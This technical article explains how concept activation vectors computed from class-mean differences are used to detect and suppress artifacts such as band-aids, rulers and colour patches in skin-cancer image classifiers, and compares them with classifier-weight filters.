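# Concept vectors from class means for finding and removing artifacts in image classifiers

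## Artifacts, shortcuts and directions inside a network

An image classifier is a program, now usually a deep neural network, that assigns each image one of a fixed set of labels. It learns its rule from images that people have labelled, and training does not restrict that rule to the parts of the image that matter. If doctors often place a ruler beside cancerous lesions, a ruler is evidence of cancer in the training set, and the network may learn to predict cancer from rulers. A feature such as the ruler, which has no valid bearing on the task, is called an artifact. A shortcut is a prediction strategy that relies on an artifact correlated with the label in the training data.

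One way to deal with shortcuts is to represent the artifact as a direction in the space of the network's activations, the numbers it computes between image and label. An engineer can use this direction to look for the artifact, test whether predictions depend on it and weaken its influence. Researchers have mostly taken the direction from the weights of a small classifier trained to detect the artifact. For an artifact that is either present or absent, *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025) instead proposed using the mean activations over images with the artifact minus the mean over images without it.

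### How a shortcut arises

Much of the literature uses the term "Clever Hans behaviour" rather than "shortcuts", after a Berlin horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. In 1907 it emerged that the horse was getting its correct answers from the examiner's body language (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2020, *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*). Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, link the same failure in networks to a simplicity bias. When several cues predict the label, networks tend to learn the ones that are easy to fit, such as watermarks, colour casts or background textures, at the expense of more complex features that are relevant to the task.

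Anders and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. Their data are points in a plane. Two classes, A and B, differ in height, so the trained model separates them with a horizontal boundary. They then shift some class A points to the right, as an artifact might, and retrain the model. The boundary tilts, and being further to the right now counts towards class A, although height alone would still separate the classes. The tilted boundary classifies every training point correctly, so the change can't be detected from training accuracy.

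### Band-aids, rulers and ink

Skin cancer is the recurring medical example in this work. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) publishes dermoscopic images (magnified photographs of skin lesions) with diagnoses. Its 2019 collection, ISIC2019, has become a popular benchmark for concept-based methods because, according to Rane, Simnacher and colleagues in *ICON decomposition* (2026), its images contain artifacts that act as shortcuts in skin-cancer models. *Artifact-Based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models* (2022) uses seven annotated types of artifact in ISIC images, including hair, gel bubbles and dark corners. Pahde and colleagues focus on band-aids, rulers and skin markers.

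Anders and colleagues report that colourful band-aids appear in only one class of ISIC2019, melanocytic nevus (benign moles), which is also the largest class. A network that treats a band-aid as a sign of a harmless mole may classify a melanoma next to a band-aid as benign. Rulers are instead associated with malignancy because clinicians measure the lesions that worry them, as *CAMEO* (2026), a study of bias across skin tones, points out. Surgeons also use skin markers to mark a site in ink. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) includes pictures of the same lesions with and without this ink, which separates the effect of the ink from that of the lesion. Some of the ink was drawn on the skin before a second photograph, and some was superimposed electronically.

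The most detailed numbers on the size of the damage come from Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models for Skin Cancer*. They used a different selection of ISIC images, 2,506 malignant and 19,298 benign. Elliptical coloured patches, which they believe are colour calibration charts, appeared in 46% of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. They trained VGG16, a standard convolutional network, on 80% of the images and tested it on the rest. Its sensitivity, the share of malignant images it classified as malignant, was 0.902. Its specificity, the share of benign images it classified as benign, was 0.750 overall, but 0.999 on benign images with a patch and 0.537 on those without.

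Nauta and colleagues then altered the test images. When they used a second network to paint skin over the patches, specificity on those images fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The patches therefore explain part of the gap between the two groups, though they suspect that patches also tend to accompany lesions that are more plainly benign. Pasting patches into malignant images reduced sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191. Painting skin over the same regions caused no comparable drop, so the loss did not come from covering the lesion. Some of it may still come from the patches being unfamiliar. When the team retrained a classifier on images with the patches painted out, pasted patches still reduced its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512, about half the original model's loss.

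An ordinary test score does not reveal this problem. The test set is usually a random sample of the same collection, so patches are as common in its benign images as they were in training, and still absent from the malignant ones. The shortcut therefore gives the right answer on the test images too. Delzer and Bender note that validation data, which developers use to compare and select models, often carry the same correlation, so validation scores are also inflated. ISIC2019, for example, came without a labelled test set, so Anders and colleagues held back a tenth of the training images, on which their VGG-16 reached an accuracy of 82.15%. That figure includes any moles that the model classified correctly because of their band-aids.

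Pahde and colleagues showed this reliance by cutting band-aids out of images that contain them and pasting them into test images that do not. The accuracy of their uncorrected VGG16 fell from 0.83 on the clean images to 0.75 with band-aids added. A vision transformer, which has a quite different design, fell from 0.89 to 0.82. These losses are modest compared with the large drop in sensitivity that Nauta and colleagues measured, though the two measures are not directly comparable. According to Anders and colleagues, naturally occurring artifacts can be expected to have modest effects because they almost always appear alongside valid signs of the class, and so influence the model less than a deliberately planted trigger.

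### Activations, the model head and heatmaps

Someone has to notice an artifact before they can paste it into images, and measuring the resulting loss of accuracy doesn't provide a way to correct the model. Looking inside the network helps with both finding artifacts and correcting the model.

A deep network computes its prediction in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Pahde and colleagues split the network $f$ at a chosen layer into two functions. The feature extractor $a$ maps an image $x$ to the $m$ numbers that the layer produces, and this vector, $a(x) \in \mathbb{R}^m$, is the image's activation. The model head $\tilde f$ turns the activation into a prediction:

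$$f(x) = \tilde f(a(x)).$$

A convolutional layer produces a grid of values for each of many channels, and $a(x)$ is the vector containing all of these values. For example, the last convolutional layer of VGG16 has 512 channels on a 14-by-14 grid for an input of standard size, so $m$ is 100,352. The head gets information about the image only through $a(x)$, so a band-aid can affect the diagnosis only by changing $a(x)$.

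An attribution heatmap scores each pixel of an image by its contribution to one prediction and displays the scores as colours. *Dermoscopic Dark Corner Artifacts Removal* (2023) reports that Cassidy and colleagues trained a wide range of networks on ISIC images and found from heatmaps that the networks frequently focused on hair, air pockets and rulers.

Many of the measurements discussed later use a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts from the output score, treats it as a quantity of relevance and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until it reaches the pixels. Suppose that neuron $k$ holds relevance $R_k$, and that neuron $j$ in the layer below has activation $a_j$ and feeds into $k$ with weight $w_{jk}$. In the simplest version of the rule that Anders and colleagues give, neuron $j$ receives from $k$ the share

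$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}}\, R_k ,$$

which is its share of the input to $k$. Adding up what $j$ receives from every $k$ gives $R_j$, and the step repeats one layer down. Since each step only redistributes relevance, the total stays the same, and it makes sense to ask what fraction of it lands on a ruler.

Heatmaps are limited as a tool for finding artifacts. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) object that each map concerns a single image, so a person must inspect many before concluding anything about a class, and that users can't choose which concept a map picks up. They also cite work in which networks with randomised weights produced maps similar to those of the trained network. Finally, some artifacts have no specific location for a map to highlight, such as when the images of one class are brighter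 than the others.

### A concept as a direction

Kim and colleagues instead start with a concept that a person can name and look for it in the activations. Some researchers look for a single neuron that responds to the concept, but the approach here allows the concept to spread over many neurons, each contributing in a fixed proportion. These proportions define a direction in $\mathbb{R}^m$.

Anders and colleagues give a simple model of why an artifact might correspond to a direction. Let $s$ be a list of zeros and ones that records which concepts an image contains, and let $P$ be a matrix with one column for each concept. If the vector that represents the image is $Ps$, then inserting the artifact changes one entry of $s$ from 0 to 1. This adds the artifact's direction, which is its column of $P$, to the vector, whatever else the image contains.

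Real networks fit this picture only approximately, and the fit depends on the layer. Pahde and colleagues expect early layers to encode colours and edges, and layers closer to the output to encode more abstract concepts, such as band-aids. Anders and colleagues found results consistent with this in their band-aid experiments. The direction they computed at layer 4 of their VGG-16 responded partly to the mole itself, while the one from layer 10 isolated the band-aids. If a layer encodes a concept in a strongly nonlinear way, a single direction will miss part of it, so some researchers have represented concepts as regions of activation space.

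Kim and colleagues gave the direction its name, concept activation vector (CAV), and a recipe. Collect a set of images that show the concept and a set that do not; for some of their own concepts they used about 30 pictures from a search engine. Run both sets through the network up to the chosen layer and record the activations. Then train a linear classifier to separate them, that is, find weights $h \in \mathbb{R}^m$ and a number $b$ for which

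$$h^\top a(x) + b$$

is positive for images with the concept and negative for images without it, as far as possible. The activations at which this expression equals zero form a flat boundary between the two sets. The weight vector $h$ stands at right angles to the boundary, on the side of the concept, and it is the CAV.

Researchers can then use the vector to rank new pictures by how closely their activations align with it. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes against a CAV for "CEO", and the top three showed pinstripes, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example pictures. A CAV captures whatever distinguishes the two sets of examples, including differences that nobody intended.

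The definition of a CAV is also loose. Kim and colleagues describe a CAV informally as pointing towards the activations of the concept's examples, but they compute the perpendicular to a boundary that separates those examples from others. These two directions can differ, and Pahde and colleagues base their case for the class-mean vector on that difference.

### From labels to a corrected model

Work on an artifact begins with labelling the images that contain it. People can do this by hand. Where that is too laborious, Spectral Relevance Analysis can cluster heatmaps to suggest groups of images that the network classifies on similar grounds, although Delzer and Bender found that it works poorly on complex features and very small groups. The labelled activations yield a direction, called a concept activation vector (CAV), which needs checking because even two randomly chosen sets of images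 will produce one.

A sound direction helps to locate the artifact in individual images, but it doesn't show whether the model uses the artifact. Rane and colleagues demonstrated this with a microscope-lens artifact they created. They trained one VGG-16 on lesion images without the artifact and another on data in which 40% of the melanoma images had it, then ran test images containing the artifact through both. To measure how strongly each layer encoded the artifact, they divided the variance of the layer's activations among concepts. The early layers of both networks encoded it. In the first network its share of the variance faded several layers before the output, while in the second it stayed large up to the prediction. Testing whether a model relies on an artifact therefore has to involve the model head. The TCAV score, which Kim and colleagues introduced together with the CAV, does this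 by measuring how the prediction changes as activations move along the vector.

The next step is to correct the model, for example with class artifact compensation (ClArC), a family of methods that suppress the direction in the activations or fine-tune the model to ignore it. The corrected model is then tested on images without the artifact and on the same images with the artifact added to each, because it must be accurate on both.

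## Computing the vector from class means

Once an engineer has labelled which images contain the artifact, the class-mean vector takes a single subtraction. The engineer runs the images with the artifact through the network up to the chosen layer and averages their activations, which gives $\bar a^+$. The same step for the images without the artifact gives $\bar a^-$, and the vector is

$$h = \bar a^+ - \bar a^- .$$

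Pahde and colleagues call this vector a pattern-CAV, and a CAV taken from the weights of a trained linear classifier a filter-CAV. The pattern-CAV needs no training and has no settings to tune.

Class means entered the CAV literature in two ways. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a Cambridge master's thesis, Martin (2019) wanted CAVs that would change less when someone swapped a few example images. He started from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an activation to the class whose mean is closer. Its boundary is perpendicular to the line between the two means, so its weight vector is the class-mean vector $\bar a^+ - \bar a^-$, which is computed without using an optimiser to separate the two sets.

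The other route began in neuroimaging, where Haufe and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that a linear classifier's weights mix the signal of interest with unrelated variation. Kindermans and colleagues applied this point to explanations of single predictions in 2018, and Pahde, Weber and colleagues (2022) applied it to CAVs for artifacts in *PatClArC*. That paper was the first version of the 2025 one, which does not cite Martin's thesis. Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) used the same subtraction in *ConEx*, a method that explains predictions through automatically discovered concepts, and they cite the thesis for the subtraction's robustness.

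### Choosing the images

The two sets of images should differ in the artifact and in as little else as possible. The class label is the obvious danger, because the artifact tends to accompany one label. Suppose that a timestamp adds a vector $h^*$ to an image's activation and that being a melanoma adds a vector $c$. If melanomas make up a share $p^+$ of the images with a timestamp and $p^-$ of those without, the subtraction gives on average

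$$h^* + (p^+ - p^-)\,c .$$

If every timestamped image is a melanoma but only a fifth of the others are, the vector contains $0.8c$. Suppressing the vector would also suppress part of what the network uses to recognise melanoma. Taking both sets from the melanoma class makes $p^+$ and $p^-$ equal to 1, which removes the $c$ term. In *PatClArC*, Pahde and colleagues therefore computed the vector only from images of the affected class. This doesn't help with features that accompany the artifact within the class, which a later section covers.

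The choice of images without the concept also matters. Martin studied this with Inception v3, a network trained on everyday photographs. He used the TCAV score, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly the concept "striped" influenced the network's predictions of "zebra". He compared the same pool of 50 striped pictures with different sets of random pictures. In a first trial, switching to another random set changed the score greatly, while reshuffling which pictures he used for training changed it little. He then combined ten random sets with ten reshuffles and calculated the standard deviation of the resulting 100 scores. His baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples.

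| How Martin computed the CAV | Standard deviation, middle layer | Standard deviation, late layer |
|---|---|---|
| One SVM, trained by a randomised procedure | 0.054 | 0.284 |
| Average of 100 such SVMs | 0.021 | 0.166 |
| Class means, 50 random pictures | 0.012 | 0.085 |
| Class means, 500 random pictures | 0.010 | 0.042 |

Averaging 100 SVMs removes most of the randomness of training, so the further improvement in the third row comes from using class means. But a stable vector can still be wrong, and Martin had no independent measurement of the true direction to check his vectors against. He also compared ordinary visual concepts with a random background set, which is a looser comparison than one between two groups of melanomas.

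Elisha and colleagues use a segmentation model to outline the concept in each picture and keep only the activations from inside the outline. They argue that using whole pictures brings background into the vector. For the set without the concept, they use outlined regions that show other concepts.

### Choosing the layer and recording the activations

The vector must be computed at a layer that encodes the artifact. This can be checked by training a linear classifier at each layer and measuring how well it detects the concept in new images. When Martin did this at eleven points in Inception v3, accuracy for textures was very high by the fifth point. Accuracy for scenes such as roads started much lower and rose gradually through the network, and average accuracy for colours rarely exceeded 0.9 at any point. The choice of layer also depends on the correction that will follow. Pahde and colleagues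 corrected their convolutional networks at one of the last three convolutional layers and their vision transformer at its last fully connected layer. In the 2022 experiments on small images, they computed vectors after the first convolutional layer and also directly from the pixels.

Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) warn in *Explaining Explainability* that CAVs for the same concept can be inconsistent between layers, so a vector computed at one layer can't be relied on at another. CAVs can also depend on where in the image the concept appears, which matters for how the engineer records the activations.

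The two common ways to turn a convolutional layer's grids of values into a vector are flattening, which keeps every value, and pooling, which replaces each channel's grid with a single number, usually its average. Martin flattened a late layer of Inception v3, with 2,048 channels on an 8-by-8 grid, and got vectors of 131,072 numbers. Pooling would have left 2,048. Pahde and colleagues identify the largest entries of their vectors by convolutional filter, which suggests one number per channel. Elisha and colleagues average the finished vector over the grid when they want to locate a concept. With class means, averaging over the grid before or after the subtraction gives the same result, because both operations are linear. The order generally does matter for a vector taken from a trained classifier, because training on pooled activations is a different problem from training on flattened ones.

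Flattening suits an artifact that always appears in the same place, such as a timestamp in one corner. A band-aid can be anywhere, so each grid position captures it only from the images in which it covers that position, and the flattened vector becomes a blurred map of the band-aid's usual positions. Pooling avoids this by discarding position, but a small artifact contributes little to an average over the whole grid.

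If a later calculation requires it, the last step is to normalise the vector by dividing it by its length. Before normalising, the length of $h$ measures how far apart the two class means are. TCAV scores don't depend on the length, because they use only the sign of the model's response. Projection methods, which remove the component of an activation that lies along the vector, need a vector of length 1.

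### Deriving the formula

Pahde and colleagues derive the vector from a regression. A filter-CAV comes from predicting the label from the activation, and they reverse this and predict the activation from the label. Let $t$ be an image's label, 1 with the artifact and 0 without. Their model is

$$a(x) \approx t\,h + b ,$$

where $b \in \mathbb{R}^m$ is a baseline activation and $h \in \mathbb{R}^m$ is the change that comes with the artifact. For $n$ images, stack the activations as the rows of a matrix $A$ and the labels in a column $\mathbf t$, and write $\mathbf 1$ for a column of ones. The best fit solves

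$$\min_{h,\,b}\ \lVert A - \mathbf t h^\top - \mathbf 1 b^\top \rVert_F .$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so this is ordinary least squares. Column $j$ of the matrix involves only $h_j$ and $b_j$, which means that the problem splits into $m$ separate regressions, one for each neuron:

$$\min_{h_j,\,b_j}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(A_{ij} - t_i h_j - b_j\right)^2 .$$

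Setting the derivative with respect to $b_j$ to zero gives $b_j = \bar A_j - \bar t\, h_j$, where bars denote averages over all images. Substituting this back and setting the derivative with respect to $h_j$ to zero gives the usual slope of a regression line, the covariance divided by the variance. Collecting the slopes into one vector,

$$h = \frac{1}{\sigma_t^2\, n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(a(x_i) - \bar a\right)\left(t_i - \bar t\right),$$

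where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels.

To see why this is a difference of means, let $\pi^+$ be the share of images with the artifact and $\pi^-$ the share without. The average label $\bar t$ is $\pi^+$, so $t_i - \bar t$ equals $\pi^-$ for an image with the artifact and $-\pi^+$ for one without. There are $n\pi^+$ images in the first group and their deviations from $\bar a$ add up to $n\pi^+(\bar a^+ - \bar a)$. The second group works the same way, and the covariance becomes

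$$\pi^-\pi^+\left(\bar a^+ - \bar a\right) - \pi^+\pi^-\left(\bar a^- - \bar a\right) = \pi^+\pi^-\left(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-\right).$$

The variance of a yes/no label is also $\pi^+\pi^-$. Dividing the covariance by this variance gives $h = \bar a^+ - \bar a^-$, and the baseline $b$ is $\bar a^-$.

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons. Two images with the artifact have activations $(5, 2)$ and $(7, 4)$, and three without it have $(1, 3)$, $(3, 1)$ and $(2, 5)$. The class means are $(6, 3)$ and $(2, 3)$, so $h = (4, 0)$. Regression gives the same first entry, since the covariance of the first neuron with the label is 0.96, the variance of the label is 0.24, and $0.96 / 0.24 = 4$. The second neuron also varies, but its mean is the same in both groups, so its entry is 0.

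The shares $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ cancel, so unequal group sizes do not bias the vector. This matters because artifacts are often rare. In one experiment, Pahde and colleagues inserted timestamps into just 1% of the melanoma images. The label coding affects only the vector's length. The main text of their paper uses labels of $+1$ and $-1$, for which the same formula gives half the difference of the means.

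If all labels are yes or no, the regression gives the same result as subtracting one class mean from the other. It is useful when labels can take other values. For example, an engineer could label each image with the share of it that a ruler covers, and $h$ would then be the change in activation per unit of coverage. Pahde and colleagues leave such labels to future research, but in 2022 they noted that a predictor's output can replace missing artifact labels, and such an output may be a probability.

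The regression can also include prior knowledge, and they give a sparsity constraint as an example. A common form adds a penalty proportional to $\sum_j |h_j|$ to the sum of squares. Because each neuron has its own regression, this penalty moves every entry of the class-mean vector towards zero by the same amount, and entries smaller than that amount in magnitude become exactly zero. This would limit the vector to the neurons that respond most to the artifact, but it would add another setting to tune.

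### Rescaling and noise

Some neurons produce much larger numbers than others, and engineers sometimes rescale activations to even them out. The pattern-CAV scales with the activations. If neuron $k$'s activations are all multiplied by $\gamma$, both of its class means are too, so $h_k$ becomes $\gamma h_k$ while the other entries stay the same. With $h = (1, 1)$ and a factor of 1,000 on the first neuron, the new vector is $(1000, 1)$, which points almost entirely along the first axis. Pahde and colleagues describe the pattern-CAV as invariant under such scaling, but their proof establishes that it changes in this way.

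The vector should scale with the activations in this way because it is meant to describe what the artifact does to them. If inserting a band-aid moved the activation by $(1, 1)$ before the first neuron was scaled by $\gamma = 1000$, it moves it by $(1000, 1)$ afterwards, and the vector changes to match. The corresponding weight of an unpenalised logistic regression is instead multiplied by $1/\gamma$, as the next section explains. An engineer who rescales the activations before averaging has to undo the scaling in the finished vector before using it inside the network, which gives the same result as not rescaling. Adding a constant to a neuron has no effect on the vector, because the constant cancels in the subtraction.

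Noise is a separate matter. Suppose that each activation includes a random term $\varepsilon$ with mean zero that is independent of the label. Its contribution to the expected covariance is

$$\mathbb E\left[\varepsilon\,(t - \bar t)\right] = \mathbb E[\varepsilon]\;\mathbb E\left[t - \bar t\right] = 0 ,$$

so the expected vector is unchanged. The noise can be large, and it can be correlated between neurons. It can also consist of real image content, such as variation in skin tone, as long as that content is equally common with and without the artifact. Pahde and colleagues use the word distractor for any variation in the activations that is unrelated to the concept, whether it is noise or another feature.

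The result concerns the average over many hypothetical samples, and in any one sample some noise remains. If the noise in a neuron has standard deviation $s$, the error in that neuron's entry of $h$ has standard deviation

$$s\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n^+} + \frac{1}{n^-}} ,$$

where $n^+$ and $n^-$ are the numbers of images with and without the artifact. For 30 of each, this is $0.26s$. Raising the number without the artifact to 3,000 only reduces it to $0.18s$. The size of the smaller set limits the precision, and with artifacts that is usually the set that contains them.

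### Few examples and wrong labels

Martin tested small sets by discarding examples. Removing any one of his 34 training pictures of stripes barely changed the class-mean vector, and its cosine similarity to the original was mostly about 0.999. He then computed the vector from only four of the pictures, chosen at random, and repeated this 50 times. The TCAV scores stayed in a fairly narrow range, but the vectors changed noticeably, with cosine similarities as low as about 0.75. For pictures of grassland the lowest was about 0.6. Martin suggests that grassland pictures have less in common with each other, and their activations were indeed further from their mean, at an average distance of 98.8 against 75.3 for stripes. This agrees with the error formula, since a more varied set has a larger $s$. Logistic regression was about as stable as class means in this test, so the advantage of class means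 over an SVM does not extend to every classifier.

Pahde and colleagues ran a similar test with an artifact, using the timestamps they had inserted into ISIC2019 and the penultimate layer of VGG16. Here they could measure alignment, the average cosine similarity between the vector and the change in activation when the timestamp is inserted into an image. As they reduced the number of known timestamp images, the pattern-CAV remained better aligned than the filter-CAVs. When they mislabelled a growing share of clean images as containing the timestamp, the filter-CAVs' alignment fell rapidly, while the pattern-CAV's stayed high.

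A short calculation explains the tolerance for wrong labels. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the images labelled as having the artifact are really a random selection of clean ones. Their average is then $(1-p)\,\bar a^+ + p\,\bar a^-$ in expectation, and subtracting $\bar a^-$ leaves

$$(1-p)\left(\bar a^+ - \bar a^-\right).$$

The vector gets shorter and keeps its direction. If a fraction $q$ of the images labelled clean also contain the artifact, the factor becomes $1 - p - q$.

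Martin observed this shortening when he mixed random pictures into his striped set. In a two-dimensional projection, the striped set's mean moved towards the random set's mean, and the vector changed mainly in length. Of the four methods he compared, class means gave the vectors closest to the original and the least variable TCAV scores. However, adding 50 random pictures to 34 striped ones shortens the expected vector to 40% of its original length without reducing the sampling error in proportion. The TCAV scores still drifted down towards 0.51, the value he obtained from CAVs that represent no concept.

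The calculation also assumes that the mislabelled images are a random selection. If an annotator mistakes pale gel bubbles for band-aids, the mislabelled images all contain gel bubbles, and their average differs from $\bar a^-$. The vector then turns towards gel bubbles, and collecting more images labelled in the same way does not correct it.

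## Why a trained classifier's weights point elsewhere

A linear classifier trained on the same labelled activations generally gives a different vector than the class means do, even with perfect labels and unlimited images. A neuron can help the classifier detect the artifact even if the artifact never changes that neuron's activation.

### Filters and patterns

This difference first caused trouble in neuroimaging, where researchers train classifiers on recordings from many sensors to tell, for example, which hand a person is imagining moving. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues contrast two uses of such recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (2013), a preprint of their 2014 article. A brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient has to read the brain's state accurately, and a classifier's weights are suitable for that. A surgeon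 deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where the activity comes from, and could cut in the wrong place if they took large weights as a sign of activity.

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector a filter, because multiplying the data by it extracts the signal. A pattern describes how strongly, and with which sign, the signal appears in each sensor. In an image classifier, the neurons correspond to the sensors, and the signal is the presence of the artifact.

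Their simplest example has two sensors. The first records $s + d$, where $s$ is the signal and $d$ is a distractor such as the heartbeat, and the second records only $d$. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives exactly $s$, so the best filter is $(1, -1)$. The pattern is $(1, 0)$, since the second sensor records no signal. One can infer from the two nonzero weights only that at least one sensor records the signal.

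A filter has to amplify the signal and suppress the distractors. The pattern would be the best filter for amplifying the signal, but suppressing distractors turns the filter away from the pattern unless the distractors are at right angles to it. In another of their examples, the class means differ only in the first sensor, yet the best filter is proportional to $(1, 2)$. It misleadingly gives the sensor without the signal twice the weight, with the same sign.

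### A worked example with two neurons

Pahde and colleagues transfer the problem to activations in a simulation with two neurons. The artifact adds 1 to the first neuron and nothing to the second, so its direction is $(1, 0)$. Each neuron has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and a shared source of noise pushes both neurons along the direction $(\sin\tau, \cos\tau)$. For $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\tau = 45°$, the covariance matrix of the noise is

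$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The difference of the class means is $(1, 0)$, apart from sampling error. For Gaussian noise that is the same in both classes, linear discriminant analysis gives the best possible linear classifier. Its weights are the inverse of the noise covariance times the difference of the means:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{0.11}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} \propto \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

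The cosine similarity between this filter and the artifact's direction is $0.6/\sqrt{0.61} = 0.77$, an angle of about 40 degrees.

The negative weight is useful because the second neuron measures the shared noise. Dividing the filter by 0.6 gives $(1, -0.83)$, so the score is the first neuron's activation minus 0.83 times the second's. The two class means stay 1 apart, since the artifact doesn't affect the second neuron, but the variance of the score falls from 0.60 to 0.18.

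The filter therefore better separates images with the artifact from images without it. The AUC is the probability that a random image from the first group scores higher than a random image from the second. With Gaussian noise it equals $\Phi(g / (\sqrt{2}\,s))$, where $g$ is the gap between the mean scores, $s$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 0.82 for the class-mean vector and 0.95 for the filter. However, the filter is a less accurate description of what the artifact does than the class-mean vector.

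The tilt depends on the relative amounts of shared and independent noise. If $\sigma^2$ were 1, the cosine similarity would be 0.95. With no independent noise, the filter would become $(1, -1)$, as in the heartbeat example. It would then separate the classes perfectly at an angle of 45 degrees to the artifact.

### Converting a filter into a pattern

Haufe and colleagues show how to recover the pattern from a filter. Let $\Sigma_x$ be the covariance matrix of the activations of all the images together, and let $\hat s = w^\top x$ be the score that the filter gives to activation $x$. The corresponding pattern is

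$$a = \frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{var}(\hat s)} .$$

In the example with two neurons and equally many images in each class, the artifact itself adds 0.25 to the variance of the first neuron. Multiplying the filter by the resulting covariance matrix gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.85 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6\\-0.5\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.26\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

which points along the artifact's direction. The noise covariance alone would give $(0.11, 0)$, which has the same direction.

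The conversion works because $\Sigma_x w$ lists each neuron's covariance with the score. The second neuron's covariance is zero because the filter has cancelled the noise that the neuron and the score would otherwise share. An engineer can compute these covariances one neuron at a time, without building the full covariance matrix, which would have about ten billion entries for a flattened layer of 100,352 neurons.

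The formula also shows that an engineer could interpret the weights directly if the neurons were uncorrelated and had equal variances. $\Sigma_x$ would then be a multiple of the identity matrix, so the filter and the pattern would have the same direction. Haufe and colleagues consider uncorrelated channels very unlikely in real neuroimaging data. There is little reason to expect uncorrelated neurons in a network layer either, since they all respond to the same image.

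The formula also solves the regression behind the pattern-CAV, with the classifier's score in place of the artifact label. Haufe and colleagues note that using the label directly gives the same pattern if the classifier is an ordinary least-squares regression. In that case, converting the trained classifier's weights gives the direction of the class-mean vector, which can be computed without training a classifier.

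For other classifiers, any noise left in the score also enters the covariances and distorts the converted pattern. This happens with ridge regression, which penalises the squared length of $w$. The penalty has the same effect on the direction of $w$ as adding a constant $\lambda$ to each diagonal entry of $\Sigma$. In the example, the filter becomes proportional to $(0.6 + \lambda, -0.5)$.

| Vector | Direction | Cosine similarity with the artifact | AUC |
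|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | $(0.6, -0.5)$ | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Filter, $\lambda = 1$ | $(1.6, -0.5)$ | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Class means | $(1, 0)$ | 1.00 | 0.82 |

As the penalty grows, the filter turns towards the class-mean vector and becomes a worse detector. Converting the penalised filter gives $(1.11, 0.5)$, which lowers its cosine similarity with the artifact from 0.95 to 0.91 because the penalised score still contains some of the shared noise. When labels are available, it is therefore better to use the class means than to convert a penalised filter.

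Haufe and colleagues tested all these vectors in a simulation with 64 sensors on an 8-by-8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a distractor six times as strong appeared in the upper left and upper right. The rest of the data was random correlated noise. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, trained logistic regression with and without penalties, and correlated each resulting vector with the true pattern.

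The unpenalised filter reached a correlation of 0.44. Penalising the absolute size of the weights raised this to 0.65, and penalising their squared size raised it to 0.76. All three filters had large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. The converted patterns reached between 0.96 and 0.99. So did the covariance of each sensor with the class label, which has the same direction as the difference of the class means. Using correlations with the label instead of covariances reduced the result to 0.87, because a correlation divides by the sensor's standard deviation and so understates the signal wherever the distractor is strong.

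The team chose the strength of each penalty by cross-validation, which selects for accurate prediction on new data and does not necessarily bring the filter as close as possible to the pattern. A penalty that sets many weights to zero does not solve the problem either, because a sparse filter can extract a signal that is present in many sensors.

The conversion is still in use in neuroimaging. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional Connectivity* applies it to SVM weights to work out which brain connections matter.

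### Patterns for every neuron

*Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017, a preprint of their 2018 conference paper) applied the conversion throughout a network. Each neuron is a linear filter that multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. A rectifier usually follows, which sets negative sums to zero. Several methods for explaining a prediction work backwards through these weights to the pixels. The resulting pictures therefore show how the network extracts the signal, but viewers tend to mistake them for the signal itself.

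Their two-dimensional example has a signal along $(1, 0)$, a distractor along $(1, 1)$ and no other noise. If the distractor rotates, the weights must also rotate to stay at right angles to it. If the signal rotates instead, only the length or sign of the weights changes. In this extreme case, the direction of the weights depends entirely on the distractor.

PatternNet, a method by Kindermans and colleagues, replaces each neuron's weights with its pattern in the backward pass, which gives an estimate of the signal in the image. A variant, PatternAttribution, uses the entry-by-entry product of weights and pattern and produces a heatmap. Since a rectifier discards negative sums, the weights only have to cancel distractors in the inputs that activate the neuron. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate two patterns per neuron, one from inputs that activate it and one from inputs that don't.

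To test the patterns, they subtracted the estimated signal from each neuron's inputs and measured how well a linear function of the remainder could still predict the neuron's output. If the estimate is good, the prediction should be poor. In a VGG-16 trained on everyday photographs, using the weights as the signal's direction removed some of the information in the first layer, but did little better than a random direction in higher layers. Patterns removed much more. A single pattern per neuron did about as well as two in the convolutional layers, but in the last, fully connected layers the single pattern left considerable information in the remainder.

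Single patterns did worse in a second test. The team used each method's heatmap to rank small patches of an image by importance, replaced the patches one after another with their average colour, and recorded how fast the network's confidence fell. Pairs of patterns gave the fastest fall by a large margin, while single patterns ranked below the weights.

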